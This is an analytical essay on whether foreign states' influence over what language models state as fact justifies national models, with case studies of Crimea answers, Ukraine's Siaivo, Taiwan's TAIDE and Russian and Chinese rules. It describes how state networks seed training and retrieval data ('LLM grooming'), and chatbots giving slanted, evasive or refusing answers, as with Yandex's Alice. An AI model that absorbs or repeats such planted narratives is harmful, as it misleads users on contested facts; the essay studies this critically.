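# Foreign influence over what AI models say as an argument for national language models

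## How a model comes to state something as fact, and what a national model can change

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT by adding instructions, filters and often live web search to language models. A national language model is one that a country builds or adapts, with state backing or a stated public purpose, to serve that country. One reason governments give for funding these models is the fear that hostile states can shape what widely used models present as fact. Taiwan, for example, began a project in 2023 partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots, according to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024).

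Whether a national model would help depends on where foreign influence enters. The question "Whose is Crimea?" is a convenient test case. Russia annexed the peninsula from Ukraine in 2014 and has held it since, but Ukraine and much of the international community reject the annexation. A model learns about the dispute only from text, which reaches it in stages.

### From web page to answer

The first and largest stage is pretraining. A developer collects text, mostly from the web, and the model predicts each next word in it. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next word more probable. It does not separate true sentences from false ones. If "Simferopol", the name of Crimea's capital, comes before "Russia" on many pages and before "Ukraine" on many others, the model learns both continuations. Which one it produces depends on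 how often each occurred and on the surrounding words, including the language of the question.

*Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion article by the software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky, tries to measure this for C4, a Google collection of web text that developers have used to train many models. C4 holds 34.1 million documents in English, Ukrainian and Russian that mention Crimea. Almost 900,000 of them (2.61%) tie it to Russian addresses such as "Simferopol, Russian Federation". State media and their proxies account for only about 5% of that group; the rest are university registers, hotels, bank directories and weather forecasts. The count relies on a filter built for the article and doesn't show how the other 97% of documents describe Crimea. *crimea sovereignty validation*, a public dataset of web excerpts, includes similar pages, such as a car-hire site that promotes "Simferopol,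 Russia" and a mineral catalogue that lists a hill in "Kerch, Crimea, Russia". It gives both the same label as a biography of a pianist born in Yevpatoria in 1909, when Crimea did belong to Russia.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. The developer then trains it further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This post-training sets how the model replies, when it refuses and how it treats disputes. For example, a developer could train it to respond to questions about Crimea by giving the position in international law, describing both claims, or declining to answer.

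*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) gives some idea of how much later training can change a model's answers. It compares four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. They are Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it, Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian use and Saiga for Russian use. Each model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised position and the Kremlin's on ten contested subjects. Asked in Russian, with a prompt that called for careful analysis, all four gave the recognised position on Crimea exactly 75%. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Saiga gave the recognised position 95% and Lapa only 30%, the opposite of what one would expect from their intended users. Their answers listed much the same facts, but Saiga's labelled the Kremlin's claims as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as arguments of equal standing.

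So further training can greatly change a model's verdict without changing the facts it states. It is less clear why the answer about Crimea did not change. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large amount of legal documentation on the annexation in the training text, but the models' shared base model would explain it equally well.

The next influence is the chatbot's instructions, which the operating company writes and the model receives before the user's question. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Asked in Russian who Crimea belonged to, GPT-4 answered Russia but noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. Asked in Ukrainian, it answered Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. When told to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. When told to reason from demographics, it reversed its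 original answers, giving "Ukraine" in Russian and "Russia" in Ukrainian.

Companies can also filter an answer after the model has produced it. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Ihor Samokhodskyi describes a screen recording of Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. Alice wrote that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. Seconds later, a refusal replaced the text.

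In the last stage, retrieval, many chatbots fetch web pages or documents when a question arrives and answer from them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, favoured Russia on Crimea without documents. When given Wikipedia passages, which largely supported Ukraine, its answers shifted consistently to Ukraine. In a harsher test across 251 disputed territories, models received passages in a different language from the question, and the tilt that usually came with the question's language reversed. Documents do not fully determine the answer, though. On the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, GPT-4o treated one neutral English passage as support for Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese, and as support for China when it was in Chinese.

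### Three routes for a foreign state

A foreign state can get its text into the training data. State news sites do this merely by publishing. Some operations seem to do it deliberately, publishing text in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it, which researchers call LLM grooming. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many pretraining collections. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive whose monthly releases contain about two billion items, and an archived page may never reach a model, since developers filter what they take. How much such text changes models' answers is contested. The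 hotel and weather pages enter the training data by the same route, although nobody wrote them as propaganda. Russia changed the addresses by holding the territory, and the pages reflect that change.

A state can influence a chatbot's answers faster through the web pages the chatbot retrieves than through its training data, because the state does not have to wait for anyone to train a model. Retrieved pages matter most in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compared English-language facts from Russian and Ukrainian state media and found that Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of them on most of ten Crimea topics, including the 2014 referendum and the Kerch Strait Bridge. Independent newspapers have also covered Crimea heavily, so the shortage of reliable sources is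 smaller than those figures suggest. The shortage is greater on subjects such as the supposed US-Ukrainian "biolabs", a Kremlin falsehood that DFRLab notes has received little non-Russian reporting.

An operator who spots a bad site can immediately block it from retrieval. DFRLab argues that the effects of text in the training data can be corrected only by training the model again. This is true of the parameters, but GPT-4's answer on Crimea changed after one instruction, and GPT-4o-mini's changed when it was given a few passages. An operator who knows about a fault can therefore often correct the model's answers without retraining, but unnoticed faults are harder to address.

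The remaining route is legal power over the company that makes the model. Chavez notes that Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values. In Russia the pressure has been public. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions. It also quoted Igor Ashmanov, a member of the Human Rights Council, who complained that chatbots offered children two versions of what happened in Bucha and said "the child should have one answer."

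A government that can compel AI companies can influence their models' post-training, instructions, filters and retrieval all at once, without having to flood the web with content. This control affects people abroad only to the extent that they use those companies' models. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, later orders to the company don't affect that copy, but any influence introduced in training remains.

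### What counts as a faulty answer

Foreign influence can affect an answer in four ways. One is by introducing false claims, such as that the Bucha massacre was staged or that the UN has recognised Crimea as Russian.

A slanted framing reports something real in words, or with an emphasis, that favor one side. For example, Russian state media write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media write that Russia "annexed" it. False balance is another kind of slanted framing. Samokhodskyi found that Western chatbots endorsed no propaganda on seven well-documented facts about the war, but objected that one chatbot, when asked who provoked the war, replied that it "depends on one's perspective".

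An answer can leave out something the reader needs even if every sentence in it is true. Researchers at Harvard put nine questions to five chatbots on one day in July for Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Asked who benefits from the war, China's DeepSeek named the United States, Turkey and North Korea, but not China, a major supplier of drone parts to both sides.

A model can also refuse to answer. When the researchers in the same test asked Alice who started the war, it replied in Russian that it was best to remain silent. When they asked for a reply in English, it answered "Russia".

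Auditors put set questions to models and score the answers, but they measure different things. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives. According to ITC.ua, it counted repeated falsehoods (33.55% of cases) separately from refusals (18.22%). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted sources instead, and 18% of the answers in its study cited Russian state-linked material, as The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports. That figure doesn't measure falsehood, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to rebut it.

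Other studies measure which side a model favours. For *Exploring the biases of large language models*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon had 27 models choose among four answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs opposing statements, such as one that bases a legitimate claim to Crimea on Russia's historical ties and one that bases it on Ukraine's recognised borders. Its labels record which side each statement supports, not whether the statement is true.

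A model's score can depend heavily on the measure used. In English, Alice refused six of Samokhodskyi's seven questions (86%). That is a good result if we count repeated falsehoods but a terrible one if we count correct answers.

### Four ways to build a national model

Training from scratch gives a builder the most control, because the builder chooses the pretraining text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers blocked known disinformation sites in every language. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because they considered most of it to be produced under Russian law and systematically one-sided. Only training from scratch can keep "Simferopol, Russian Federation" out of the model's parameters altogether, and it does so only if the filter catches hotel listings as well as state media.

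Training a model also takes a great deal of text. According to Chavez, Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models on 980 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word), compared with about 13 trillion for GPT-4. A small developer that needs more text will probably use the same public archives as everyone else, and DFRLab considers smaller developers less likely to filter those archives rigorously.

Continued pretraining starts from an open-weight base model and trains it on further text, usually in the national language. Singapore built its second SEA-LION model this way, starting from Meta's Llama 3. The builder controls the added text and every later stage. The original training text still influences the model, however, and the builder generally cannot determine exactly what it contained.

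Post-training alone is cheaper still. *From Bytes to Borsch* (2024) describes tuning Gemma and another open model, Mistral, for Ukrainian with a purpose-made set of questions and instructions. Developers can use this method to teach a model how to frame Crimea and when to decline to answer. Where the examples give no guidance, the model relies on what the base model learned.

The lightest method leaves the model unchanged and controls which sources it uses to answer a question, such as an encyclopedia or a government archive. Corrections take effect as soon as somebody changes the sources, but the answers depend on which ones are chosen. When Russia Matters asked the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia who benefits from the war, the chatbot based its reply partly on a page from Quora, where anyone can answer questions. If the model runs on a foreign company's servers, the company can still alter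 it. Australia's national science agency, which Chavez quotes, has warned of foreign models being "abruptly changed in some way".

| Method | Pretraining text | Post-training | Instructions and filters | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Builder chooses all of it | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Continued pretraining | Builder adds to the base model's text | Builder | Builder | Builder |
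| Post-training alone | Base model's maker | Builder adds to the maker's | Builder | Builder |
| Retrieval from chosen sources | Model's maker | Model's maker | Shared, if the maker hosts the model | Builder |

### Sovereign AI

Governments often present these projects as part of "sovereign AI". Chavez defines the term as a national government's policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines it more loosely, as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. It divides AI into layers, from minerals, energy and chips through networks and data to models and applications, and concludes that almost no country can control them all. The two think tanks behind the report take money from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell AI to governments, but the dependence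 on foreign chips it describes is hard to dispute. Venkatasubramanian (2026) notes that companies now market "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models as products.

Of these layers, the model most directly affects the answer about Crimea. A government can run a foreign open-weight model in a data centre on its own soil, under its own law, and get the same answer as everyone else who downloads it. It can also control the answer while depending on foreigners for nearly everything else, as Singapore did when it trained SEA-LION on Amazon's cloud with American chips.

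## The case for building at home to keep an adversary's claims out

When Ukraine's government began to explain why the country needs a language model of its own, it reached for Crimea. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo*, a web page about the planned model, links to a June 2025 interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, under the headline "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". (LLM stands for large language model.)

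Fedorov had announced the project three months earlier. According to Espreso's *Ukraine announces development of its first Ukrainian-language AI model* (2025), he said it would strengthen national security, because foreign models may incorporate Russian propaganda or fail to fit the Ukrainian context. In August his deputy, Oleksandr Bornyakov, told NV (2025) that Ukraine needs an AI whose thinking does not rest on the open web, with the Russian propaganda found there. In his view, its answers should come from material held by libraries, state archives and public institutions.

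Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's chief AI officer, made the strongest version of this argument in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*. He accused Russia of "poisoning" the models on the market and concluded that "we need to have our own primary source of truth". He wanted the Ukrainian model to state unequivocally who Crimea belongs to, why war broke out in eastern Ukraine, and what the Russian-backed "people's republics" in Luhansk and Donetsk really are.

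Others on the project describe a problem that arises without deliberate poisoning. Misha Nester heads digital products at Kyivstar, the mobile operator building the model. He argues in dev.ua's *A large language model from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and Kyivstar* (2025) that Ukraine spent its history inside empires, so texts written from a Ukrainian point of view are a minority online. If nobody changes that, he says, children will ask a model about history and be told "Not everything is so clear-cut", a phrase Ukrainians associate with excuses for the invasion. Roman Kyslyi, who took over the ministry's AI centre in 2026, told Шевченко (2026), in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that Russian propaganda enters training data simply because the web has more text in Russian.

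The imbalance that Nester and Kyslyi describe would remain even if Russia closed every propaganda site. It also fits Dobrovolsky's count, in which few of the pages that placed Crimea in Russia came from state media. Tsvok's version of the argument, by contrast, requires a deliberate operation to succeed.

Countering propaganda is only one of Ukraine's reasons for building its own model, and officials sometimes don't mention it. Fedorov, in *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, gave three others: keeping data within Ukrainian infrastructure, analysing battlefield data, and giving agencies and companies something to build services on. Tsvok also expects the Ukrainian model to be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper than foreign ones, partly because foreign models tend to split Ukrainian text into more tokens, and users pay by the token. Ukraine might well have started the project without the propaganda argument,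 so the decision to build is weak evidence that officials think that argument is enough on its own.

### Siaivo

Ukrainians chose the name Siaivo ("radiance") in a March 2026 vote in Diia, the state's app for public services. The model is built by continuing the pretraining of an existing one, which keeps the cost low. Bornyakov estimated $1–3 million, and dev.ua's *Ukrainian answer ChatGPT* gives a range of $1.5–8 million from Dmytro Ovcharenko, the AI centre's technical head. Главком's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) reports that Kyivstar pays the full cost and hires the engineers, while the ministry is responsible for strategy and content. After testing, Kyivstar will hand the model to the state, which plans to let anyone download it.

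The base model comes from Google. Главком and InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) name Gemma 3, while Волошин's *Україна будує власний «цифровий мозок»* (2026) reports that the full-size model will start from the newer Gemma 4. Both could be right if only the small trial version uses Gemma 3, but InternetUA's article is the later one and doesn't mention a change. Either way, Google, an American company, chose most of the text the model will have learned from, and the training runs on its chips. This does little to weaken the case for building at home, which concerns hostile states, and Ukraine does not count the United States as one. The centre did exclude Chinese models as a base, according to dev.ua's (2025) summary of an interview with Ovcharenko.

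Building Siaivo on Gemma conflicts with what Bornyakov promised, because Gemma has already learned from public web content, including whatever Russian propaganda Google's filters missed. Siaivo's builders can only add Ukrainian text and hope it outweighs what Gemma learned. Latvia's TildeOpen comes closer to what Bornyakov described, since its developers trained it from scratch and filtered Russian text themselves.

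Much of the effort has therefore gone into finding that text. InternetUA reports that the team is collecting and checking material from about 90 state bodies, research institutes, universities and media organisations. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes of historical documents, official acts and scholarly works, some of which still exist only on paper. A committee of more than 70 experts assesses the model in four fields: language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. The criteria include resistance to disinformation, bias and invented facts.

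The schedule has slipped repeatedly. Fedorov first promised a launch in November or December 2025. In January 2026 he moved the beta test to the spring, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beta testing of national LLM planned for spring 2026* (2026), but that date passed too. In June, Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* reported that the team was still finishing a trial model of four billion parameters, meant mainly to let the engineers practice training, testing and tuning before they pay for a large one. A closed test of the small model began that month, and the large one was planned for mid-November.

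In August the new minister, Oksana Ferchuk, gave the current dates for Siaivo in Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*: a test version by the end of December 2026 and public access in January 2027. Until then only invited testers can use it.

Волошин gives several causes for the delay. Copyright or other legal protection covers many of the texts, others had never been scanned, and the team had to build a system to anonymise and clear them. Ukraine has few people who have trained large models. Using Google's chips instead of the usual Nvidia ones meant rebuilding part of the training process. Data still seems to be a bottleneck. On 9 November 2026, InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) carried an appeal for volunteers to compare machine-read archive pages with the original scans,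 correct the errors and mark which text is handwritten. Some of those pages may be meant for later versions, but November is late to be proofreading training text for a model due in December.

### Taiwan's TAIDE

Taiwan shares Mandarin with China, its adversary, so a Taiwanese user can use a Chinese chatbot as easily as an American one. In the 2024 article *TAIDE*, Murphy, an analyst with a background in national security, writes that reliance on Chinese AI by Taiwanese firms and agencies could lead to industrial espionage, cyber attacks and "discourse competition", in which Chinese models spread misinformation, set Taiwanese people against their government and make the Chinese Communist Party look better. Murphy expects foreign models in general to have "incidental biases" and Chinese ones to have overt biases that serve the party.

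The Taiwanese government's science council started TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in April 2023. The people who run it worry about American models too. Chang Chau-lyan, who heads the national supercomputing centre, says in Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) that 90% of the Chinese-language text in mainstream international models comes from China, so they answer questions about Taiwan from a Chinese perspective. The article gives no source for the figure. Lin Yen-ting, who helped build a rival Taiwanese model, TAME, and worked on Meta's Llama models as an intern, says in AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* that developers train on a snapshot of the web in which China dominates the Chinese-language part, so the models "learn that culture and ideology".

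A ban on Chinese chatbots in government offices would address much of what Murphy fears, but it would not change the answers American models give. The imbalance in the text therefore matters more to the case for a domestic model.

Chang also says that many people think TAIDE should replace ChatGPT with a Taiwanese equivalent, "but that was never the idea". It concentrates on translating between Chinese and English, writing emails, summarising, and writing articles. Somebody who wants to know whether Taiwan has ever been part of the People's Republic would not obviously turn to a tool for these tasks. Taiwan Panorama does report that within a year TAIDE could give accurate and complete answers about Taiwan, but it describes no test, and the project licenses the magazine's own archive. Other licensed sources include the Central News Agency, the public broadcaster, legislative databases and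 several dictionaries.

In 2025 AmCham Taiwan reported that work on TAIDE had apparently stalled or been "suspended". Its sources included Wesley Kuo, whose company Ubitus supported the rival model TAME, and TAIDE's developers did not answer its questions. The report also linked the model's limits to its training data, much of which came from government sources. In January 2026 Taiwan Panorama reported that TAIDE was still under development, that companies and universities were already using it for applications in farming, health care and manufacturing, and that a new supercomputer was on the way. Neither Kuo nor Taiwan Panorama is a neutral source, since his company backed a competitor and the magazine supplies training text for TAIDE. By both accounts, however, TAIDE has become a model for developers to build on rather than a chatbot that many Taiwanese use.

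Taiwan has since worked on providing text that any developer can use. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online* announced a collection of over 2,000 datasets from more than 200 government agencies. Its standard licence terms spare developers from negotiating copyright with each agency, an obstacle Kuo had complained about. However, the collection holds 600 million tokens, while TAME's developers trained on 500 billion, about 800 times as much. It is also strong on subjects like language, art, biology and geography. Its dictionaries of Taiwanese and Hakka should help a model sound less like Beijing, but they contain little about who governs Taiwan and why.

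### Four claims

Supporters argue, roughly, that a model learns from whatever text is plentiful, and an adversary with more speakers and a motive will always publish more. A company in California has little reason to check its model's answers in Ukrainian, or to care how Taiwanese people describe their own country. Only the country itself has both the archives to correct the record and a reason to do so. Supporters conclude that it should build a model and put it where its citizens will use it.

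For that to justify a national model, four things have to be true:

1. Hostile states change what widely used models say, by enough to matter.
2. A model built at home would resist this influence.
3. That model would not put the home government's line in place of the adversary's.
4. Enough people would use it, and no cheaper remedy would do as well.

The argument needs all four claims to be true. If foreign influence is negligible, there is no problem to solve. A domestic model that absorbs the same influence would not reduce it. A model that replaces one government's line with another's may serve the state but does not leave its users better informed. Even a sound model cannot affect what people believe if nobody uses it. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, and treated the claims as independent, would give the whole argument a 41% chance.

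The officials mostly assert the extent of foreign influence without citing evidence. Tsvok mentions no test when he speaks of poisoning. Julian Chu, a Taiwanese industry consultant who favours sovereign AI, told AmCham Taiwan that "we don't know how much data is poisoned and how much is biased". Which problem is larger matters because the remedies differ. Developers can block a propaganda network once somebody has identified it, but a shortage of Ukrainian or Taiwanese text calls for more text. Whether foreign influence is "enough to matter" also depends on how it is measured. Nester's example, a model that tells a child things aren't so clear-cut, contains no false statement, so an audit that counts falsehoods would miss it. Texty's test of which side 27 models favour is closer to what he has in mind.

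Whether a domestic model would resist an adversary's claims depends on how its builders make it, and Siaivo's method adds to Gemma's training rather than replacing it. The extra Ukrainian text should shift answers most when the question is in Ukrainian. When a user asks in Russian, as many Ukrainians might, the answer draws more on what Gemma learned from Russian pages. GPT-4's two answers on Crimea differed in this way, and Lapa, another adaptation of Gemma 3 for Ukraine, treated the Kremlin's "Nazi regime" claim as a respectable argument when asked in Russian. Siaivo's builders can correct such answers in post-training if they test for them in both languages. If they add web search, they also have to keep out the same propaganda sites as other developers do.

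Officials will find it hardest to show that the model wouldn't simply repeat the government. Tsvok wants it to be "pro-Ukrainian", and dev.ua reports that the ministry wants a clear pro-Ukrainian answer to the question "Whose Crimea?". Ukraine's position on Crimea is also that of international law, so a truthful model and one that repeats the government would give the same answer. A better test would be a question on which the evidence embarrasses the Ukrainian government, such as one about corruption in army procurement or abuses in mobilisation. The phrase "primary source of truth" and the decision to leave content to a ministry are not reassuring.

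There are safeguards. *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, a government account from Digital State UA, calls the expert committee independent. A more convincing safeguard is the ministry's plan to publish both the model and the Ukrainian datasets made for it. If it publishes them, Ukrainian journalists and opposition politicians will be able to ask Siaivo awkward questions and inspect the texts behind its answers. That wouldn't prevent a slant, but it would make one much harder to hide. By contrast, outsiders can't see the training text or filters of Yandex's Alice.

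The claim about use seems to count against both projects, since neither expects to draw people away from ChatGPT. Nester answers that Siaivo doesn't have to, because people will use Diia or an educational service and the Ukrainian model will be working "under the hood", like infrastructure. This is a reasonable plan, but it greatly narrows the benefit. A Ukrainian who asks ChatGPT about the war gets ChatGPT's answer with or without Siaivo, and few people open an app for taxes and passports to ask who owns Crimea. The link with Diia is also a little unclear. InternetUA lists Diia's assistant, Diia.AI, among the services that Siaivo will support, but Ferchuk said she didn't think the public launch would be connected with Diia.

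Cheaper remedies have support inside the ministry. Kyslyi concedes that Ukrainian products will struggle to match the quality of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. He says that small open models such as Gemma 4 already give decent answers without modification, and will answer with the right context if connected to the right sources, which is why he has made open data a priority. He still wants Ukrainian products, but mainly so that data stays in the country. ZN.UA's *Мінцифри обиратиме моделі штучного інтелекту, які працюють на серверах України* (2026) also reports that the ministry prefers models it can run on its own servers, free of remote control by a supplier. An unmodified Gemma would satisfy that preference.

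A free foreign model might also do the work about as well. In August 2026 the ministry launched a ranking of models by their performance in Ukrainian. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 4 among the leaders, alongside two models adapted for Ukraine, Lapa and MamayLM. The tests cover translation, reading, school-leaving exams, reasoning and following instructions, so the ranking doesn't show which model copes best with Russian narratives. But Siaivo still has to beat a free alternative that improves every time Google releases a new version. INSAIT, a friendly Bulgarian institute, has also already supplied part of what Ukraine set out to build, since it made MamayLM and runs a free public chat in Ukrainian.

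### Where the case is strongest

The argument is stronger for a small language, mainly because each added page makes up a larger share of the available text. A few million extra pages can change a good deal of what a model learns in a language with little text on the web, whether they come from a hostile state or the home country's archives, but they barely change what it learns about a subject that English-language writers have covered for decades. The largest open collection of Ukrainian text that dev.ua describes, Malyuk, holds 17 billion tokens, little more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training text. A government with full archives can realistically hope to double the stock of good Ukrainian text, which nobody could do for English.

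Foreign companies also have less reason to look for faults in how their models handle a small language. According to InternetUA, international rankings mostly tested models in English and checked Ukrainian through machine translation, which hid errors specific to Ukrainian. This argument is weakening, however. Kyslyi says volunteers' datasets have already moved Ukrainian from a low-resource to a mid-resource language.

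Taiwan shows that speakers of a large language can also be exposed to an adversary's claims. Mandarin has more than enough text, but Taiwan's 23 million people write a small part of it, and China's 1.4 billion live under a government that polices what they publish. The risk depends on how much of the text in a language the adversary's side writes. Ukraine's position differs slightly because Russia publishes mostly in Russian, a related language that many Ukrainians read and search in. Countries whose adversary writes in a distant language have less to fear from ordinary web pages such as hotel listings. That distance protects them less against deliberate operations, since machine translation lets a network like Pravda publish cheaply in any language.

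The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people would use the model. The state can avoid this problem by using the model itself. An agency can run its services on the model without persuading anyone to give up ChatGPT. It can test the model before each update, and it has reasons beyond propaganda to want one it controls, because citizens' questions contain personal data. A wrong answer also does more harm when it comes from the state. If a chatbot on a ministry's website called Crimea disputed, Russian media would quote it as an admission.

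Schools are the most important case. Ukraine plans to use Siaivo in a tutor in its education app, Mriia, where children will ask about history, as Nester imagined. They will also be the users least able to notice if the tutor leaves out something the government would rather not discuss.

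## The same argument as Russia, China and Vietnam make it

Vladimir Putin also wants his country to have its own models, and gives much the same reason. In November 2026 he said that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to its users, and that Russia should therefore control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models "to prevent the influence of alien values on society". *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), from TV Rain, an independent Russian channel that works from exile, quotes the remarks. In 2023 Putin had similarly accused Western search engines and generative models of ignoring Russian culture.

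Other officials draw the same conclusion. Alexander Zhuravsky of the presidential administration called for an AI that is "sovereign, nationally oriented" and in line with "our traditional values", according to Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Putin proposes control over models made in Russia as the remedy for a danger he says comes from abroad.

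Chinese leaders put the argument in terms of sovereignty. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion" and "intervening in other countries' internal affairs", and asks suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Earlier that year *China Daily*, a state newspaper, warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation.

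### Russia's test of values

Russia's first AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories. A "sovereign" model comes entirely from a Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce the whole process of building it. A "national" model may use foreign components, including a foreign base model, if they carry an open licence and a Russian company controls the result. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, both kinds must have a developer controlled by the Russian state or a Russian citizen without a foreign passport, and both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country.

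Both kinds must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". According to dev.ua's *Russia wants to create a "sovereign" AI with "correct" values*, a 2022 presidential decree sets out these values, which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, collectivism and "historical memory". The law has no list of forbidden questions. *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects developers to go further than the law requires, for instance by refusing questions or defaulting to official terminology. It also quotes the deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, as saying in April that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers.

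The plan for the check has already changed once. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026) reported in August that several accredited laboratories would test the models, partly by trying to trick them into breaking their own rules. The FSB, Russia's security service, would help write the criteria. The draft rules that TV Rain found on 30 November instead assign the testing to a single state-funded institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and let the institute query it without limit. The institute would score the answers against reference data, partly by using other models as graders, and the test questions would become public. The rules are due to take effect in March 2027. Nobody seems to have settled how to measure a notion like historical memory, which SecurityLab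 calls the main unsolved problem.

A developer can skip the test, but only approved models get preferences in state procurement and access to data in government systems. Their developers may also train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible online. Copyright is one reason Siaivo has been delayed in Ukraine. Russia has largely removed that obstacle, but only for developers whose models meet the state's standard for answers.

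The law's definition covers foreign models, but its check does not. In *Один ум хорошо, а два лучше* (2026), the Russian lawyer Stanislav Rumyantsev gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of models that meet the definition. The law does not ban them, but from March 2027 it lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may operate. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, say that this power is aimed mainly at state information systems but that the eventual list could be broader. Systems already in use have until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia. So the law doesn't yet stop a Russian from asking ChatGPT about Crimea, though a Russian school or ministry may lose that option.

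Russia already had domestic models when it passed the law, but they had disappointed the officials who wanted them. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes nationalists' anger at Russian models that would not say outright that the occupied regions belong to Russia. The center advocates for Ukraine, but its account fits Medvedev's attack on Yandex's "cowardly" chatbot. The state added a test because domestic models had not given the answers it wanted.

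### China's standard and Vietnam's law

China began regulating AI answers three years earlier. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. The draft of April 2023 had required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version calls only for effective measures to improve accuracy. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

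*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, set numerical thresholds for these duties, and China issued a national standard on the same subject in 2025. Under the 2024 version, developers must reject any source of training text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes the political offences above. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should not answer.

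The model must also refuse no more than 5% of the questions on a second list, which covers China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse to discuss history, and needs to give it an approved way of doing so.

The Chinese measures cover foreign models offered to the public in China, and the regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The 2024 document also tells companies that build on somebody else's model to choose one that the authorities have registered, which in practice rules out American models. The measures exempt services that the Chinese public can't use, but Chinese models keep much of their training when people abroad adopt them.

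Vietnam fits the pattern less closely. Its AI law, which took effect in March 2026, classifies systems by risk, somewhat as the European Union does, and has no equivalent of Russia's examination in values. Its general principles include respect for Vietnamese culture. The law covers domestic organisations and foreign ones active in Vietnam, and foreign suppliers of high-risk systems need a contact in the country.

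Vietnam limits what people and platforms may say through other legislation. Its 2018 Cybersecurity Law banned distorting history and "denying revolutionary achievements" online, and it also applied to foreign companies. A chatbot that described the Communist Party's land reform of the 1950s as a series of killings would clearly risk breaking such a rule. The one-party state can therefore police chatbots' answers without a special test for models or a claim that only a domestic model is safe.

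### Russia's export offer

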